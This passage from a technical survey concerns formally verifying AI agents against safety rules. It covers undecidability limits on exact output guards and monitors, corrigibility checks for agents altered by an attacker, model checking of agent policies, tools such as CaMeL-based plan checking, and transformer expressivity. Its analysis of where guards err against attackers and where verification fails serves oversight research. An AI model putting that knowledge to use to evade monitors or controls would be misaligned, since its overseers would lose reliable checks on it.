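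Behaviour in this sense doesn't include timing. A program that waits three steps and then pays has the same behaviour as one that pays at once, so the delay rule isn't behavioural and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Properties of the code aren't behavioural either. A checker can reject every program that contains a payment instruction, but it will also reject some harmless programs that never reach that instruction.

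### Exact guards and exact monitors

Amer and colleagues also ask when a filter on a language model's outputs can be perfect. The specification, which they call a policy, is a set B of forbidden output strings. A guard is an algorithm that takes the prompt and the output as input and blocks or passes the output. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one.

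If the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable. If B is decidable, the guard can run the decision procedure. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide B. Given any string, an algorithm can search for a prompt and a random seed that make the model produce it, then run the guard on that output. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. Without that assumption, an exact guard may exist for an undecidable B. For example, if a model produces only permitted strings, a guard that passes everything is exact.

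A regular language of banned phrases is decidable, so some guard gives the correct verdict on every string. No such exact guard exists for the set of programs that would perform a harmful action when run, because that set is undecidable. For any undecidable set B of banned strings, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings, and every sound guard, meaning one that blocks all of B, also blocks infinitely many permitted strings.

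A monitor watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop it before the next one. By the matching theorem, an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden finite traces is decidable. For LTL safety properties, these traces (the bad prefixes) form a regular language, which is always decidable, so an exact monitor exists even if the policy is an arbitrary program. The monitor only has to test each action before it happens, while a checker has to determine in advance whether any future action would violate the property. A monitor can also enforce Ray's two-counter rules by updating the counters, although no algorithm can decide whether those rules are nontrivial.

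Amer and colleagues note that infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare in practice. For any probability distribution over outputs and any δ > 0, some finite set U of strings has total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted strings in U and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks an output with probability below δ. Such a guard always exists, but if B is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct it for every U, because the construction requires knowing which strings in U are permitted.

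A low average error doesn't protect against an attacker who looks for the guard's mistakes. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each of these uses gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. This bound also applies to decidable specifications. If B is undecidable, any randomised guard that always halts errs on some output with probability at least one half.

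If the model's outputs have a maximum length n, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so an exact guard exists. But when B is undecidable, no algorithm can produce that guard from n. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any string is in B by building the guard for the string's length and running it on the string.

### Agents altered by an attacker

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the halting reduction to corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. The paper proposes an agent with five separate goals and gives deference to humans the most weight. An attacker could overwrite these goals, so Nayebi asks whether anyone can verify an agent after an attack, when its code could be any program.

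Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has a positive probability of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that performs one catastrophic action if a given program halts and otherwise does nothing. The argument includes an attacker only to justify allowing arbitrary code.

The problem stays undecidable when the agents can consult an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AI systems, as an oracle, even if the verifier can consult it too. No program with access to an oracle can decide the halting problem for programs that use the same oracle, so the original argument still applies.

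Nayebi describes a "decidable island", the set of agents whose probability of a violation within a fixed horizon of H steps is exactly zero. The proposed test simulates the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and answers "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. An agent that commits a violation in one run out of a thousand is not in the set, but it would almost always pass this test.

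More samples wouldn't give an efficient exact test. Consider an agent that tosses n coins, uses the results as truth values for the n variables of a propositional formula, and misbehaves if the formula comes out true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. An efficient test for probability zero would therefore solve the satisfiability problem efficiently, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. If every step halts, a checker can still decide the fixed-horizon problem by trying every combination of coin tosses and events, but this can take exponential time.

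Nayebi has no result on LTL, regular languages or automata beyond a fixed horizon. The paper mentions restricting agents to a class for which the problem is decidable, but does not pursue this because people are unlikely to accept the restriction.

### One program or all programs

These theorems rule out only a single algorithm that checks all such programs, and particular programs can still be easy to check. For example, an agent might run an arbitrary program internally and replace every payment with a pass. If the internal program can't bypass this layer, the agent satisfies G ¬pay whatever that program does. Some authors have nevertheless concluded from the theorems that verification is hopeless. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that this "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", because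 such a machine would be written in a language that can express every program. But the agent above can be verified even if its internal program is written in such a language.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very small Turing machines. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but could not prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and settled whether each one halts, with a proof checked by the Coq proof assistant. Among the machines that halt, the longest run takes 47,176,870 steps. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because a lookup table can decide halting for any finite collection of machines, even if the correct entries are hard to find.

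Part of that work relied on programs that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, described in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025). Each program recognises one kind of endless behaviour. A policy checker can work the same way, returning "safe" or "unsafe" only when it has a proof and "unknown" otherwise.

Even a single program can be extremely hard to check. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, is equivalent to a claim that a program can test for one whole number after another. Suppose an agent tests one number at each step and pays if the claim ever fails. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether this agent satisfied G ¬pay. It does, because the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude have proved the hypothesis. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted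 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

No checker that is always right can give an answer for every program. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, construct a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker reports that the program always halts, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts at once. An error-free checker therefore can't report that the program always halts, so the program does halt. Anyone who trusts the checker can reach this conclusion by the same argument, even though the checker can't report it. The same construction applies to G ¬pay, using an agent that pays if and only if the checker reports that it never pays.

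Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the pessimistic argument to systems that rewrite themselves, proving that for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite preserves its safety status. The theorem doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. It assumes that the rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and even then it rules out only an algorithm that works for all systems. The agent that blocks its own payments can rewrite everything beneath the blocking layer, and G ¬pay will still hold. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a more constructive conclusion from Rice's theorem,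 arguing that designers should build systems from operations already proved to be aligned rather than try to verify arbitrary models afterwards.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but points out that the problem becomes undecidable again if a certificate must cover finite systems of every size. If M has only n cells of memory, it must halt, run out of space or repeat a configuration, so a checker can find out whether it halts within that space. Deciding whether M halts within n cells for some n is the halting problem.

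## Policies with finitely many states

A policy with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states. If the environment also has finitely many states, so does the closed loop of the two, and an algorithm can check it against any formula of full LTL or any omega-regular language. The choice of LTL fragment then affects only how much computation the check takes.

A long enough trace through finitely many states must return to a state it has already visited, and the closed loop can repeat the steps in between forever. So if a closed loop with finitely many states violates an LTL formula, at least one violating trace consists of a finite beginning followed by an endlessly repeated cycle. The algorithm only has to find the beginning for a safety property, but it has to find the cycle as well for other properties.

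### Searching for a bad prefix

Suppose the office agent has one payment to make, through a bank server that is sometimes busy. At each step the agent sees the environment's events and then acts, and the letter for that step contains both. The policy has three memory states:

| Memory state | Events | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| due (initial) | revocation | pass | done |
| due | no revocation, server free | pay | done |
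| due | no revocation, server busy | pass | queued |
| queued | server free | pay | done |
| queued | server busy | pass | queued |
| done | any | pass | done |

The environment has two states. Permission starts as "active". The manager may revoke it at any step, after which it stays "withdrawn". The server may be free or busy at any step. The policy checks for a revocation before its first attempt to pay but not before a retry.

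To check G(revoke → G ¬pay), the algorithm forms the product of the policy, the environment and the rule's three-state bad-prefix automaton. A product state records where each of the three currently is. There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, of which six are reachable:

| | Policy | Permission | Automaton | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | due | active | open | B, C, D |
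| B | queued | active | open | B, C, E, F |
| C | done | active | open | C, D |
| D | done | withdrawn | revoked | D |
| E | queued | withdrawn | revoked | E, F |
| F | done | withdrawn | violated | F |

A breadth-first search, which tries shorter paths before longer ones, reaches F by the path A, B, F. The server is busy at step 0, so the payment goes into the queue. At step 1 the manager revokes permission, the server is free, and the agent pays. The formula forbids this because its ban on paying starts in the same step as the revocation. On the path A, B, E, F, the manager revokes permission at step 1 while the server is still busy, and the agent pays at step 2, so the fault isn't just a matter of timing within one step.

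If we repair the policy so that it drops a queued payment when the manager revokes permission, the search reaches only states A, B, C and D. Since these are all the reachable states and none is "violated", the repaired policy satisfies the rule on every trace, however long.

### Searching for a cycle

The reply rule, G(request → F reply), needs a different search. Consider an agent that logs each new request before it replies to anything:

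| Memory state | Event | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear (initial) | no request | pass | clear |
| clear | request | log | owing |
| owing | request | log | owing |
| owing | no request | reply | clear |

The client may send a request at any step, so the environment needs only one state.

The algorithm negates the rule, which gives F(request ∧ G ¬reply), and builds a two-state Büchi automaton for the negation. The automaton starts in the state "watching", where it can stay on any letter. When a letter contains a request and no reply, it can also move to the accepting state, "unanswered", which amounts to guessing that this request will never get a reply. The automaton stays in "unanswered" as long as no reply comes, and has no transition from there on a letter with a reply, so a wrong guess ends the run.

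The product has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 combinations, and three are reachable: (clear, watching), (owing, watching) and (owing, unanswered). From (owing, unanswered), another request leads back to the same state. This is a reachable cycle through an accepting state, so the policy violates the rule. The counterexample is the trace {request, log}, {request, log}, …, in which the client sends a request at every step and never gets a reply.

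If the agent instead always replies in the "owing" state, the same three product states are reachable, but (owing, unanswered) has no successor, so there is no accepting cycle and the policy satisfies the rule. The original policy also satisfies the rule in a two-state environment where the client always pauses for one step after a request, because the agent replies during the pause. Whether a policy satisfies the rule therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy.

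The algorithm works with the negation of the property because a single violating trace is enough to show that the property fails. *Verification*, by Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, compares two ways to set up the check. Testing whether every trace of the loop lies in the language of a nondeterministic Büchi automaton is PSPACE-complete. Testing whether two such automata have any trace in common takes only quadratic time. Negating an LTL formula adds just one symbol, so the algorithm can always use the easier test.

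### From a formula to its automaton

For a longer formula, the algorithm can construct the automaton by keeping a list of obligations that the rest of the trace must meet. Three rules update the list at each step:

- X φ becomes the obligation φ at the next step.
- φ U ψ requires either ψ now, or φ now and φ U ψ again at the next step.
- φ R ψ requires ψ now, and also either φ now or φ R ψ again at the next step.

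The automaton for the negated reply rule starts with one obligation on its list, F(request ∧ G ¬reply). At each step it can postpone this obligation, which leaves the list unchanged, or, if the current letter contains a request and no reply, replace it with G ¬reply. These two lists are the states "watching" and "unanswered".

The accepting states prevent a run from postponing a U obligation forever. The automaton also records which obligations have been pending since the last checkpoint, and sets a new checkpoint when none are left. Each of the formula's n subformulas is either off the list of obligations, on it, or on it and still pending since the checkpoint, so there are at most 3ⁿ states. Esparza and colleagues note that automata built from LTL have a special structure that lowers the bound to about n·2ⁿ. For ten subformulas, that is 10,240 states instead of 59,049.

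### What the check costs

If the closed loop has N states and the formula has length n, the product has at most N·2^O(n) states. A depth-first search finds an accepting cycle in time linear in the size of the product. It groups the states into strongly connected components, maximal sets of states that can all reach one another, and looks for a reachable component that contains an accepting state and a cycle.

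Like the test for safety properties, the check needs only polynomial memory. The algorithm guesses a path step by step and stores only the current state, one accepting state to which the path must return, and a step counter. This puts LTL model checking in PSPACE, and Esparza and colleagues credit the matching lower bound to Sistla and Clarke (1985).

They add that in practice the running time rarely grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The main difficulty is the linear factor N, the number of states, which can be very large even for a short program. A policy with 40 bits of memory may have 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion.

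The cost also depends on the form in which the specification arrives:

| Specification | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| deterministic automaton of allowed or forbidden histories, m states | polynomial, at most N·m product states |
| nondeterministic automaton of forbidden histories, m states | polynomial, at most N·m product states |
| nondeterministic automaton of allowed histories, m states | PSPACE-complete, up to N·2ᵐ product states |
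| bounded LTL formula | coNP-complete |
| Safety LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| full LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |

A deterministic automaton has one run per history, so exchanging its accepting and non-accepting states makes it accept the forbidden histories instead of the allowed ones. This does not work in general for a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several runs on a history and accepts it if any of them is accepting. One accepting run shows that a history is forbidden if the automaton accepts the forbidden histories, but if it accepts the allowed ones, the algorithm must rule out every run, which again means tracking sets of states. In the second case, if the closed loop can produce every history, the algorithm must decide whether the automaton accepts every finite word, a problem that Kupferman and Vardi list as PSPACE-complete.

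For bounded LTL, a violation is a path no longer than the formula's horizon, and an algorithm can check a proposed path in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof.

Checking Safety LTL is as hard as checking full LTL in the worst case. Suppose a Turing machine is restricted to n tape cells, and a closed loop can write any sequence of tape symbols, one per step. A Safety LTL formula of length polynomial in n can require a copying mistake to come before any accepting configuration. The loop violates this formula exactly when some trace correctly records an accepting run, and deciding whether such a run exists is PSPACE-hard.

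### What safety saves

Safety still makes the search simpler. For large systems, a checker has to represent sets of states symbolically, with formulas or decision diagrams instead of lists. To check a safety property, it starts from the initial states and adds successors until no new states appear, or works backwards from the states that violate the property. To find a cycle, it has to nest one such computation inside another, which Kupferman and Vardi describe as often infeasible. A failed safety check also returns a finite counterexample, which is easier to read than an infinite one.

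Kupferman and Vardi search first with the smaller automaton for informative prefixes, so that the size of the bad-prefix automaton does not cancel this benefit. If this search finds no violation, a second test, which needs only polynomial memory, determines whether the formula can be violated without an informative prefix. Only formulas that can, such as the convoluted one about payments, replies and log entries, need rewriting or a check that takes more computation.

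None of this affects decidability, because in a finite closed loop even the reply rule is equivalent to a deadline. Suppose the loop has N states and a request goes unanswered in its own step and the next N steps. The loop has then returned to some state without replying in between, so it can repeat that cycle forever and never reply. The reply rule therefore holds for this loop if and only if the agent always replies within N steps of a request, which is a safety property. The deadline depends on N, so no single deadline works for policies of every size.

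### Policies and environments with chance

A Markov decision process is an environment whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the agent's action. If the process is finite and the policy is fixed and has finite memory, the closed loop is a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. A Markov chain assigns probabilities to sets of traces, so correctness becomes probabilistic, as Bustan, Rubin and Vardi (2004) note.

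For the retrying policy, suppose that the manager revokes an active permission with probability 0.01 at each step, and that the server is independently busy with probability 0.2. Let q be the probability of a violation starting from B, where the payment is in the queue and permission is active. A revocation from B leads to a violation with probability one, either immediately or when the server is next free. With probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 the loop stays in B. Otherwise the agent pays while permission is still active, and no violation follows. This gives

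q = 0.01 + 0.198 q,

so q is about 0.0125. The loop moves from A to B with probability 0.198, so the overall probability of a violation is about 0.0025, or one run in 405.

An algorithm can do the same for any LTL formula:

1. It builds a deterministic automaton for the formula. A deterministic Büchi automaton isn't always enough, so the algorithm uses a richer acceptance condition, such as one that requires some states to recur forever and others to stop recurring.
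2. It forms the product with the chain. The automaton adds no choices, so the product is also a Markov chain.
3. It finds the strongly connected components that the product cannot leave. With probability one, a trace ends up in one of these and visits all of its states infinitely often. All traces that end in the same component, apart from a set of probability zero, therefore agree on whether they satisfy the formula.
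4. It solves linear equations for the probability of reaching a component in which the formula is true.

If the transition probabilities are rational, the result is an exact number, so an algorithm can compare it with any rational threshold. Making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential in the formula's length. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) avoid this in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* by eliminating the temporal operators one at a time. Their test of whether a chain satisfies a formula takes time linear in the chain's size and exponential in the formula's length. These results are about traces. Checking specifications about how the probability distribution over states changes from step to step is a different problem and can be much harder.

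Requiring a reply with probability one is weaker than requiring one on every trace. If the client of the logging agent sends a request at each step with probability 1/2, the policy satisfies the reply rule with probability one, even though the cycle search found a violating trace. Raising the probability of a request to 0.99 makes the average wait for a reply 100 steps but doesn't change this result. In a finite chain, whether a formula is true with probability one depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability.

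The appropriate requirement depends on the environment. If the client is an attacker who floods the agent with requests, the coin-tossing model is wrong, and the rule has to hold on every trace.

### Language models as memoryless policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this approach to small open-weight language models. The user supplies a finite Markov decision process, a template that turns each state into a prompt, a parser that turns each answer into an action, and a safety requirement. Starting from the initial state, the paper's tool prompts the model, parses the action, and adds the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

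The requirements were in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can bound the probability of temporal events. The experiments used only reachability, the probability of ever entering a bad state. There were three tasks:

- In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. The prompt gives only its position, its fuel level and the location of the gas station.
- In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with four holes in the ice. It moves as intended about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.
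- In Stock Market, a trader tries to increase its capital without losing all its money and stocks.

The table gives the probability of failure for each model, and for a neural network that learned each task by trial and error.

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
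| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trained neural network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

A policy can have a zero in this table without performing the task. With Mistral, only four states of Frozen Lake are reachable, but any path to the goal passes through at least seven, so the policy never reaches it. The four states and ten transitions match those of a policy that always pushes against the top edge and slides back and forth along it without falling into the water.

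Querying the language model took most of the time. The finished checks took from half a second to 4 hours 15 minutes. The longest was DeepSeek-R1 on Frozen Lake, which needed about 15 minutes per state because the model generates long reasoning before each answer. The largest finished chain had 691 states and took 11 minutes. At one second per query, querying the model for a million states would take more than 11 days.

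The method never examines the network's weights, so it works for a model of any size that runs quickly enough. But it depends on two assumptions that most deployed agents don't meet. The first is that the policy is memoryless: the model receives only a description of the current state. Most language-model agents also receive the conversation so far, along with their earlier actions and the results. The transcript is therefore part of the state, and two visits to the same grid cell can lead to different actions. A memoryless office agent could follow the revocation rule only if every prompt indicated whether the manager had already revoked permission.

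The second assumption is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to ensure this, so each result applies to one model with one seed, prompt template and parser. A different seed could give a different policy and probability. Randomness alone wouldn't make the problem undecidable, because a memoryless policy with known action probabilities also gives a finite Markov chain. But Ollama, the program that ran the models, didn't provide next-token probabilities.

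### Agent workflows

Several tools from 2026 apply temporal logic to language-model agents by checking a finite abstraction of the program around the language model. They don't check the model itself, but assume it can make any choice the program allows. If every trace of the real agent is also a trace of the abstraction, every LTL formula that holds for the abstraction also holds for the agent. A formula that fails for the abstraction may still hold for the agent, since the agent might never produce the violating trace.

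*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a graph from an agent built with any of four common frameworks. The graph's nodes are model calls, tool calls, branching points and human reviews, and its edges are the permitted transitions. The tool searches the product of this graph and a deterministic automaton, as in the check of the revocation rule. On 18 workflows that the team wrote itself, no product had more than 24 reachable states. A "yes" is valid only if the extracted graph is correct, and for one framework the tool recognises a human review by the word "human" in the node's name.

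Agentproof's specification language looks like LTL but covers only safety properties, so some formulas mean something different than they do in LTL. The expression "a -> F b" requires b to occur before a occurs again. An agent that receives a single request and ignores it forever therefore satisfies "request -> F reply", although it violates the LTL reply rule. An agent that answers two requests with one reply violates the expression but satisfies the LTL rule. One example policy, "deploy -> F approve", is meant to require approval for software deployments, but it permits a deployment before any approval. The formula (¬deploy) W approve would forbid this.

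*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) can check liveness properties. It extends CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model first writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter then runs it. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine and checks it with the model checker nuXmv before the agent calls any tool. If the plan violates a rule, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the plan. One rule, which has the same form as the reply rule, requires the agent to resolve or escalate every security ticket it creates.

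The formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express what is possible on some future path. Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples, which is true of all seven of their security rules but not of every requirement that the tool can extract from a user's prompt. For example, LTL cannot express "After checking the transactions, changing the password remains possible", because it evaluates one trace at a time.

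In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty variants of a safe plan, each of which broke a different rule. It could also reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools with side effects. The other six depend at least partly on information available only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file.

CaMeLoT checks the plan that the interpreter will execute, so it comes closer to checking the policy itself than Agentproof does. But it ignores the conditions of branches and loops, so its abstract machine can repeat a loop forever, even if the real loop handles only three emails. Unless the checker excludes these infinite paths, a plan that closes a ticket after the loop appears to violate the ticket rule. For a safety property, the extra iterations cause a false alarm only if they lead to a bad prefix that the real plan cannot produce.

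Other work limits the length of the traces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a calendar agent's tools and uses the Alloy analyser to search all traces up to a fixed length for leaks of private data. The search would miss a violation that first appears beyond that length.

*AgentLTL* (2026) evaluates the tool calls that an agent has made, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) supervises an agent's calls as it works. Neither approach needs a finite model of the agent, but a verdict on one trace doesn't establish whether traces the agent hasn't produced would satisfy the formula. The meaning of a formula also depends on what counts as a step. In the contracts system, X refers to the agent's next action and skips the tool's response, so the delay rule would forbid a payment among the agent's first three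 actions, however long they take.

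## Transformers and recurrent networks that read and write tokens

A language-model agent's transcript can grow without limit, so a finite-state check works only if the network sorts the infinitely many possible transcripts into finitely many classes. Whether it does depends partly on how many bits it uses for each number and how it represents a token's position.

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) treats a language model as a function from strings of tokens to the next token. For each token a, let L_a be the language, or set, of transcripts after which the model writes a. If every event and action of the office agent has its own token, L_pay is the set of transcripts after which the agent pays. What an algorithm can check depends on how complicated these languages can be.

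### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each position i, an attention layer computes a score for every position j, the dot product ⟨A xᵢ, B xⱼ⟩, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and A and B are maps learned in training. The layer turns these scores into weights that add up to one, averages the vectors xⱼ with these weights, and combines the result with xᵢ. Other layers change each vector separately.

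For example, suppose a layer scores every revocation 1 and every other token 0, and each position fetches the vector of the highest-scoring earlier token. If the fetched vector belongs to a revocation, permission has already been revoked. One layer can therefore compute the past formula Y O revoke.

The theorems below make different assumptions about four features:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
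| Weights | soft: proportional to e^score (softmax); average-hard: shared equally among the positions with the highest score; unique-hard: all on the leftmost or rightmost of those positions |
| Masking | none, or future masking, which hides later positions (the strict version also hides position i itself) |
| Positions | no information, or an encoding of the position added to each token's vector |
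| Precision | a fixed number of bits, a number that grows with the length of the input, or no limit |

Deployed language models use soft attention, future masking and fixed precision, usually with positional encodings. Theorists often study hard attention instead because the exponential function makes softmax difficult to analyse. Without masking or positional encodings, a transformer ignores the order of its input, so it cannot tell whether an approval came before or after a payment.

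### From a transformer to a formula

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique-hard attention and no positional encodings, where any information about order comes from masking. They prove that every such transformer is equivalent to an LTL formula on finite traces that is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description. This formula describes the policy, and the specification is a separate formula.

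For strict future masking with rightmost tie-breaking, one can build the formula layer by layer. For each vector w that can occur in a layer, let [w] be a formula that is true at exactly the positions with that vector. Consider a position with vector v, and let s be the score that it gives to a vector u. The position fetches u exactly if this formula is true there:

Y(below S ([u] ∧ ¬Y O above)).

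A position is "below" if its score is less than s and "above" if its score is greater than s. The formula holds when some earlier position has vector u, all positions after it have lower scores, and no position before it has a higher score. Both "below" and "above" are disjunctions of formulas [w], because v determines the score of each w.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every number in the computation fits in polynomially many bits, so each layer has at most exponentially many possible vectors. Translating a layer into LTL can lengthen the formulas by an exponential factor. These factors multiply across layers, so their exponents add and the total growth is still a single exponential. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger. These transformers therefore recognise exactly the star-free languages.

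An algorithm can therefore check such a transformer against a regular specification. Let K be a regular set of transcripts after which a payment would be a violation, such as all transcripts that contain a revocation. The algorithm converts the formula for L_pay into an automaton and searches its product with an automaton for K. If the product accepts no transcript, the agent never makes a forbidden payment. If it accepts one, this may be a false alarm, because the closed loop might never produce that transcript.

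The check can take a huge amount of time and memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts no string at all (emptiness) is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings (equivalence) is also EXPSPACE-complete. All known algorithms for EXPSPACE-complete problems take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

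The hardness proof uses grids of tiles with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows, in which neighbouring tiles must match. A string lists the grid cell by cell, giving each cell's column number in N bits and its tile. One attention layer compares each cell with the previous one to check that the column number has risen by one and that the tiles match. Another finds the most recent cell with the same column number, which is in the previous row. A transformer of size polynomial in N can therefore accept exactly the correct tilings, and deciding whether a correct tiling exists is EXPSPACE-complete.

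The same construction gives transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 6 this is more than 10¹⁹ tokens, so testing would not find the string. Some restrictions lower the complexity of checking emptiness. With strict future masking and leftmost tie-breaking, for example, the formula needs only one past operator, and emptiness is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time.

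### Soft attention with fixed precision

Li and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that transformers with fixed-precision soft attention, strict future masking and no positional encodings recognise exactly the languages definable in LTL with only one temporal operator. That operator is "at some earlier position", written Y O here.

With fixed precision, soft attention can give nonzero weight to only a limited number of positions. If weights below 1/1,000 round to zero, for example, the limit is 1,000. When too many earlier tokens are revocations, their equal weights all round to zero and a single layer fails to detect them. Li and Cotterell solve this by adding a second layer that looks only for revocations at which the first layer detected an earlier one. There are few of these, because the first layer stops detecting revocations once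 there are too many. At every position, at least one of the two layers gives the right answer.

The languages in this class are those with a deterministic automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The revocation rule has such an automaton, with the states "open", "revoked" and "violated". An automaton that tracks whether a request is pending does return to earlier states, because it moves back and forth between "clear" and "pending", so no transformer of this kind can determine, for transcripts of every length, whether the latest request still needs a reply. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, trained transformers generalised perfectly to longer strings for languages in the class and consistently made errors for languages outside it.

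### Closing the loop

Suppose that L_a is regular for every token a. The policy is then a finite automaton, which one can construct as follows:

1. Build a deterministic automaton for each L_a and run all of them side by side on the transcript. Their combined state determines the next token.
2. When it is the agent's turn, write this token and feed it back to all the automata. When it is the environment's turn, feed them the environment's token.
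3. Combine the result with the environment. If the environment has finitely many states, the finite-state check for full LTL applies.

For example, a transformer might issue a payment exactly when the transcript contains an approval but no revocation and no earlier payment. Its behaviour depends only on whether each of these three events has occurred, so eight memory states are enough for a transcript of any length.

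For unique-hard attention with strict future masking, the algorithm can avoid building these automata in full. The formula φ_a for L_a refers only to the past, so formulas of the form G(φ_a → X a), restricted to the agent's turns, describe the policy completely. The algorithm adds formulas for the environment and the negated specification, then tests whether some trace satisfies them all. This takes memory polynomial in the length of the combined formula, and therefore exponential in the size of the transformer. Restricting the specification to Safety LTL does not improve this worst case, because checking even G ¬pay can require testing whether the transformer's language is empty. If a client can write a message of any length, and the agent pays exactly when the transformer accepts it, then G ¬pay holds exactly when that language is empty.

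The derivation depends on four conditions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and an algorithm can compute an automaton for each L_a from the network's weights.
- The same network, with the same precision and positional encoding, handles transcripts of every length. If the agent shortens its transcript, a finite automaton must be able to carry out the shortening.
- The agent always chooses the same token after the same transcript, or samples from one of finitely many known distributions. With sampling, the closed loop is a finite Markov chain if the environment's probabilities are also known.
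- The agent's tools have finitely many states. A file that can grow without limit violates this condition.

Soft attention can also meet these conditions when the context has no length limit. If the network uses future masking and fixed precision and always adds numbers from left to right, each running sum can take only finitely many values. An automaton can keep a separate sum for each possible query vector and each possible value of the softmax denominator, and look up the right one when a new token arrives.

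Positional encodings do not prevent this if they repeat. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that encodings using sines and cosines of the position repeat at finite precision, because rounding makes every frequency rational. The automaton then only has to count positions modulo the period. Rounded sums can depend on the order of addition, so a real system that changes the order with the length of the input would need a separate argument.

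### Chain of thought

With chain of thought, a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. Lin and Barcelo cite several proofs that this makes transformers Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. In the derivation above, the model also reads back every token, but the result is only a finite automaton, so feedback alone does not make a model Turing-complete.

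In the classic construction, by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), a transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token per step. As *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it, each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the movement of its head. To find the symbol under the head, the model has to look up the last step at which the head wrote to that cell. It must therefore compute the head's position, which is the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left. This number can grow without limit, so a fixed number of bits cannot represent every position.

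According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), later constructions reduced the required precision, first to a logarithm of the input length and running time, and then to a constant. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives the constant-precision construction, which treats the context as a queue that holds the machine's tape. To simulate a machine on longer inputs, it extends the context window and adjusts the positional encoding by an explicit formula, while all other parameters stay the same. The range of positions that the model can tell apart grows even though the precision is fixed, which would not be possible with a fixed positional encoding that repeats.

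Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results describe a family of models rather than one deployed model, because the window or the precision grows with the input. They fix both and ask what happens when the text no longer fits into the window. The answer depends on the software that manages the context:

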